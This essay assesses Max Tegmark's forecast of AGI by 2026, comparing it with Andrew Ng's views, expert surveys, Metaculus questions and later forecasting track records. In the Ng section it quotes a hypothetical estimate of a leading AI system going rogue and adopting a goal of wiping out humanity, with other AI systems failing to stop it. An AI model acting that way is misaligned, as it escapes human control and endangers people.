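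Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that workarounds can lead people to misjudge when AGI will arrive. Developers make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by feeding it enormous amounts of text at once, such as a whole codebase. This takes a lot of computation, and they think it fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. If they are right, a model can look closer to AGI than it is. But a workaround that does the task may be all a company needs, and Tegmark expects the first AGI to be a hybrid. In *The Hopium Wars* he describes language models that already work with added memory, databases and other tools.

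### Andrew Ng's longer timeline

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark defends short timelines and names one critic of them, Ng. Ng believes AGI is many decades away. If so, urgent measures against it are premature and could hold back useful technology. Ng's position is hard to test because he seems not to have named a date. *2023 in AI predictions* reports that a brief search found no prediction by Ng or LeCun that AGI would not arrive by a particular date.

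Tegmark has two replies. The first is that Ng may be right, but nobody can be sure enough of that to rule out AGI in the coming decade. *Life 3.0* makes the same argument about a longer period. The argument works against anyone who is certain that AGI won't arrive within ten years, but not against someone who thinks there is a 2% chance that it will and that this is too small to justify stopping.

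His other reply is that the exact date is "irrelevant to my argument", because AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. That is true within limits. If the control problem takes another 25 years to solve, AGI in either 2030 or 2040 would come too early, but AGI in 2070 would leave time to spare. His argument therefore still depends on the very long timelines being wrong, or on control being so hard that even fifty years wouldn't be enough.

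Ng also disagrees with Tegmark about more than timing. In a 2023 statement to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, which *2023 in AI predictions* quotes, he gave a hypothetical estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction in the next hundred years. He put the chance that a leading system goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity at less than 0.1%, the chance that other AI systems fail to notice and stop it at less than 1%, and the chance that it gains the means to succeed at less than 1%. Multiplied together, these limits come to one in ten million. Most forecasts of AGI fall within the next century, so his low figure does not rest mainly on a long timeline, and he would not necessarily adopt Tegmark's view if he were persuaded that AGI was three years away.

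Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, told Wiblin that AGI could easily be more than a decade away, but he still favours a moratorium on superintelligence.

Tegmark's proposal in the essay depends less on when AGI will arrive than the pause letter did. He wants regulators to demand quantitative safety guarantees before anyone develops AGI that might escape control, much as they require the builders of a nuclear reactor to calculate the risk of a meltdown. Companies could meanwhile go "full steam ahead" with AI tools that meet safety standards. If AGI turns out to be far off, this rule would do little harm in the meantime, whereas a halt to large training runs has drawbacks whenever AGI arrives. Regulators would have to distinguish work on AGI from work on powerful tools, and Tegmark told his audience in Lisbon that the two can be separated.

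## How the revision compares with surveys and forecasting records

In September 2023, Tegmark told Albergotti that company leaders and leading researchers were now talking about AGI arriving in a year or two, not decades. Two weeks later, AI Impacts began a survey of thousands of AI researchers. Their combined forecast was that machines able to outperform people at every task were still 24 years away.

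### AI researchers before and after GPT-4

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report two surveys, one from before GPT-4's release and one from after. The first, in the summer of 2022, had 738 respondents, and the second, in October 2023, had 2,778. All had published at a leading AI venue the year before. The later survey covered six venues instead of two, but researchers from the four new ones gave similar answers, so the wider sample doesn't explain the change in answers between surveys. Both surveys kept the strict 2016 milestone of unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

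Between the 2016 and 2022 forecasts, the date by which experts gave this an even chance moved only one year, from 2061 to 2060. In the 2023 forecast it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. So Tegmark was right that expert opinion had shifted sharply, and he was right about when it shifted.

Researchers who named the year by which the milestone would have a 50% chance still put it 17 years away, and those who estimated the chance by given years put it 34 years away. Only the early end of the forecast, a 10% chance by 2027, was within a few years.

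Forecasts for particular abilities moved much less. Both surveys included the same 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, and on average the forecast dates came only one year closer. For 11 of the tasks they moved further away. Researchers already expected most of these tasks within ten years, so the dates had less room to move. Still, it is odd that the general forecast came thirteen years closer when the forecasts for tasks it covers changed so little, and it may partly reflect the mood of the field.

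Other respondents estimated when machines could take over every occupation. Their estimate moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116, which was still 93 years away. The gap between the estimates for tasks and jobs, which had appeared in 2016, remained, and Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it. People in the jobs group first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last that machines could take over. That may have reminded them how varied human work is.

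*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field. Correcting for that would presumably make the dates later still, though Grace and colleagues found that most groups replied at similar rates.

The people Tegmark talked to may well have cut their timelines to a year or two. The profession as a whole had not.

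### The 2026 panel

Long forecasts persisted through the next two and a half years of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives the results of a poll held in April and May. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events.

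The institute defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition is easier to meet than Tegmark's in that a system may fail at a tenth of the tasks, but harder in that Tegmark sets no price limit and doesn't require a product on the market.

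Panellists estimated the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the year they expected this to happen if it did. The median expert put the chance at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also put the chance at 80%, and the year at 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out a 20% chance that the panel won't recognise AGI this century. If half of the remaining 80% falls before 2050, the overall chance by then is 40%, and it reaches 50% in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it combines medians that may come from different people.

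Superforecasters have revised their views a good deal. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that in a 2022 tournament they gave about a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, and about a 21% chance by 2050. Their 2026 answers imply a chance of around 40% by 2047.

### Why company leaders give much earlier dates

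In October 2026, Demis Hassabis said he expected AGI in two to three years, around 2028 or 2029. Earlier that year he had said three to five years, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Dario Amodei said at Davos in January 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes him, along with Elon Musk's late-2024 forecast that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025.

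Definitions explain some of the difference from the surveys. The AI Impacts milestone covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, so it should come later than AGI. But Hassabis's definition is also demanding. He requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he proposes testing for this by training a system on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. The panel's definition is no harder to meet than his, yet the panel's date is about twenty years later.

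Who answers seems to matter more. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a 2025 online forecasting survey of volunteers, whose median year for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. Probably few of them had run AI companies, but people who expect rapid progress are more likely to seek out such a survey. Company leaders are even more unusual, because they see systems before anyone else does and gain when investors believe that AGI is near.

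The questions differ as well. A company leader usually names a date without a probability, whereas the panel gave a median and a condition. Someone who sees a 25% chance of AGI by 2030 and an even chance by 2050 could truthfully say it may be a few years away. The panel's experts held something like this view in 2025, giving on average a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The wording of the question matters when the institute presents such answers as probabilities, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post that quotes the figure.

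### What Metaculus asked

Tegmark's date of 2026 came from the less demanding of Metaculus's two questions on AGI. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a news story from around July 2023, gives median forecasts of January 2026 for "weakly general" AI and October 2031 for "general" AI.

The Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened in 2020, requires a single system to do things that a typical college graduate finds easy. For example, it must solve the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from a picture, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. It must also be able to explain what it is doing, so developers cannot simply combine specialised programs.

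The harder question is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). A prediction market, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, reproduces its rules. A single system must

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to unmask it;
- assemble a model Ferrari from written instructions when given a suitable robot body;
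- score 90% on average in a broad test of knowledge;
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

Manifold's copy also requires a score of at least 75% in every subject of the knowledge test. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which preserves the page as it stood in March 2026, does not include this minimum.

Neither question is about AGI as Tegmark defines it. A system could pass all four of the harder tests without being able to run a company or do original science. Another could fail to build the car even though it matched humans at every cognitive task.

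| When forecasters gave it | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About mid-2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* |
| About July 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
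| March 2026 | | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| About June 2026 | June 2028 | | Metaculus |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

Most of the fall in the forecast for the easier milestone came before GPT-4. It dropped by about 14 years during 2022 and by about two more by the summer of 2023. The forecast for the harder milestone fell by about 17 years before November 2022 and by about nine afterwards. Tegmark's account that GPT-4 overturned the timelines only partly fits these forecasts. The forecasters seem to have reacted first to the models of early 2022, as Tegmark had.

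Neither question had resolved as of the latest forecasts. January 2026 was a median, so forecasters had thought a later date just as likely as an earlier one, and missing it is not a serious failure. But every forecast since mid-2023 has put weakly general AI between one and two and a half years away, which is a reason not to rely on the current date. The forecast for the harder question has held up better. It has moved back and forth, and is now about a year earlier than when Tegmark spoke to Albergotti.

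His other Metaculus figure, superintelligence within a year of AGI, has lengthened. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI, with the middle half of the probability between eight months and almost ten years. The researchers in the 2023 survey were more cautious: their median answer was a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of reaching their milestone, and a 60% chance within thirty.

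### Whose forecasts did best

In March 2025, Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of progress with what various groups had expected. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

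Todd's own forecasts, which were bolder than most, were also too low. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers, he expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It had scored 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

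The 2026 panel underestimated the pace of progress even over a few weeks. Its median expert expected that by the end of the year, the best model would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, before the poll closed, the evaluation group METR reported a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on this measure, up from 1.5 hours when the poll opened.

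The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers, and their median estimate was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. These are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. In a 2025 survey cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving one by 2040 at 81%, while another quarter put it at 30%.

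Todd found that the company leaders Tegmark listened to gave a better picture of the 18 months after early 2025 than superforecasters did. But the leaders' timelines still need lengthening, because Todd suggests that what they expected in six months took between six and 18. If the same ratio held for AGI, which Todd doesn't claim, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine, or 2028 to 2035. The one or two years that Tegmark reported in 2023 would become one to six, or 2024 to 2029.

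Todd's pattern has exceptions. The volunteers with a median of 2030 were about right on the benchmarks for 2025, according to the AI Futures Project, which worked with Epoch AI on its *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. Todd acknowledges that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

Eighteen months of progress cannot confirm a date for AGI, because AGI arrives only when AI can do the last and hardest cognitive tasks, and nobody has yet observed how long those take. One forecaster might expect AI to master mathematics in 2030 and everything else by 2050, while another expects both by 2030. If AI masters mathematics in 2026, both forecasters predicted too late a date for mathematics, but the result is little evidence about whether the remaining tasks will take until 2050. As with GPT-4, an early success is a reason to expect AGI somewhat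 sooner.

Benchmark scores, revenue and mathematical proofs all advanced during the same burst of progress, so correct forecasts about them are not independent and count for less than the same number spread over several decades. Todd says his early forecasts predicted slow progress largely because he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. It did last, but a forecast of AGI in 2029 depends on it lasting another three years.

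### The 2026 date in December 2026

With less than a month of 2026 left, the date holds up fairly well for the weaker kind of AGI. By Tegmark's account, GPT-4 could already pass for a person in 2023. Current systems can do much more. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open mathematical problems. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can cope with unfamiliar situations. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark requires a system to work out the goals and rules of new environments without written instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between steps.

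The forecast of January 2026 was too early under the literal terms of the Metaculus question. This may be due more to the question's tests than to the limits of AI, since a company has little reason to show that its best model can finish an old video game. *None of these indicators actually imply ...*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that someone could fine-tune an existing model such as GPT-5 to pass the tests without making it generally intelligent. If so, passing them would not have been strong evidence of AGI either.

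AGI in Tegmark's usual sense has not arrived. In September, however, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Musser (2026) observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the meaning of the term has shifted. A month after Brockman's remark, Hassabis still put AGI two to three years away.

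The evidence favours Hassabis. In October, Todd thought AI was on course to complete six-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. But people carry out projects that last for months, and a system that fails one in five day-long tasks could not complete such projects unsupervised. AI also had not yet had a large effect on employment. This is weaker evidence, because companies can take years to adopt a technology, but a system that matched people at every cognitive task should eventually affect employment figures. Nobody has publicly shown a system that passes all four tests in the harder Metaculus question, which include assembling a model car, though that test requires a physical skill that AGI doesn't.

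The 2026 date was too early for AGI in the stronger sense, but the Metaculus forecasters Tegmark cited had given it only for their easier question.
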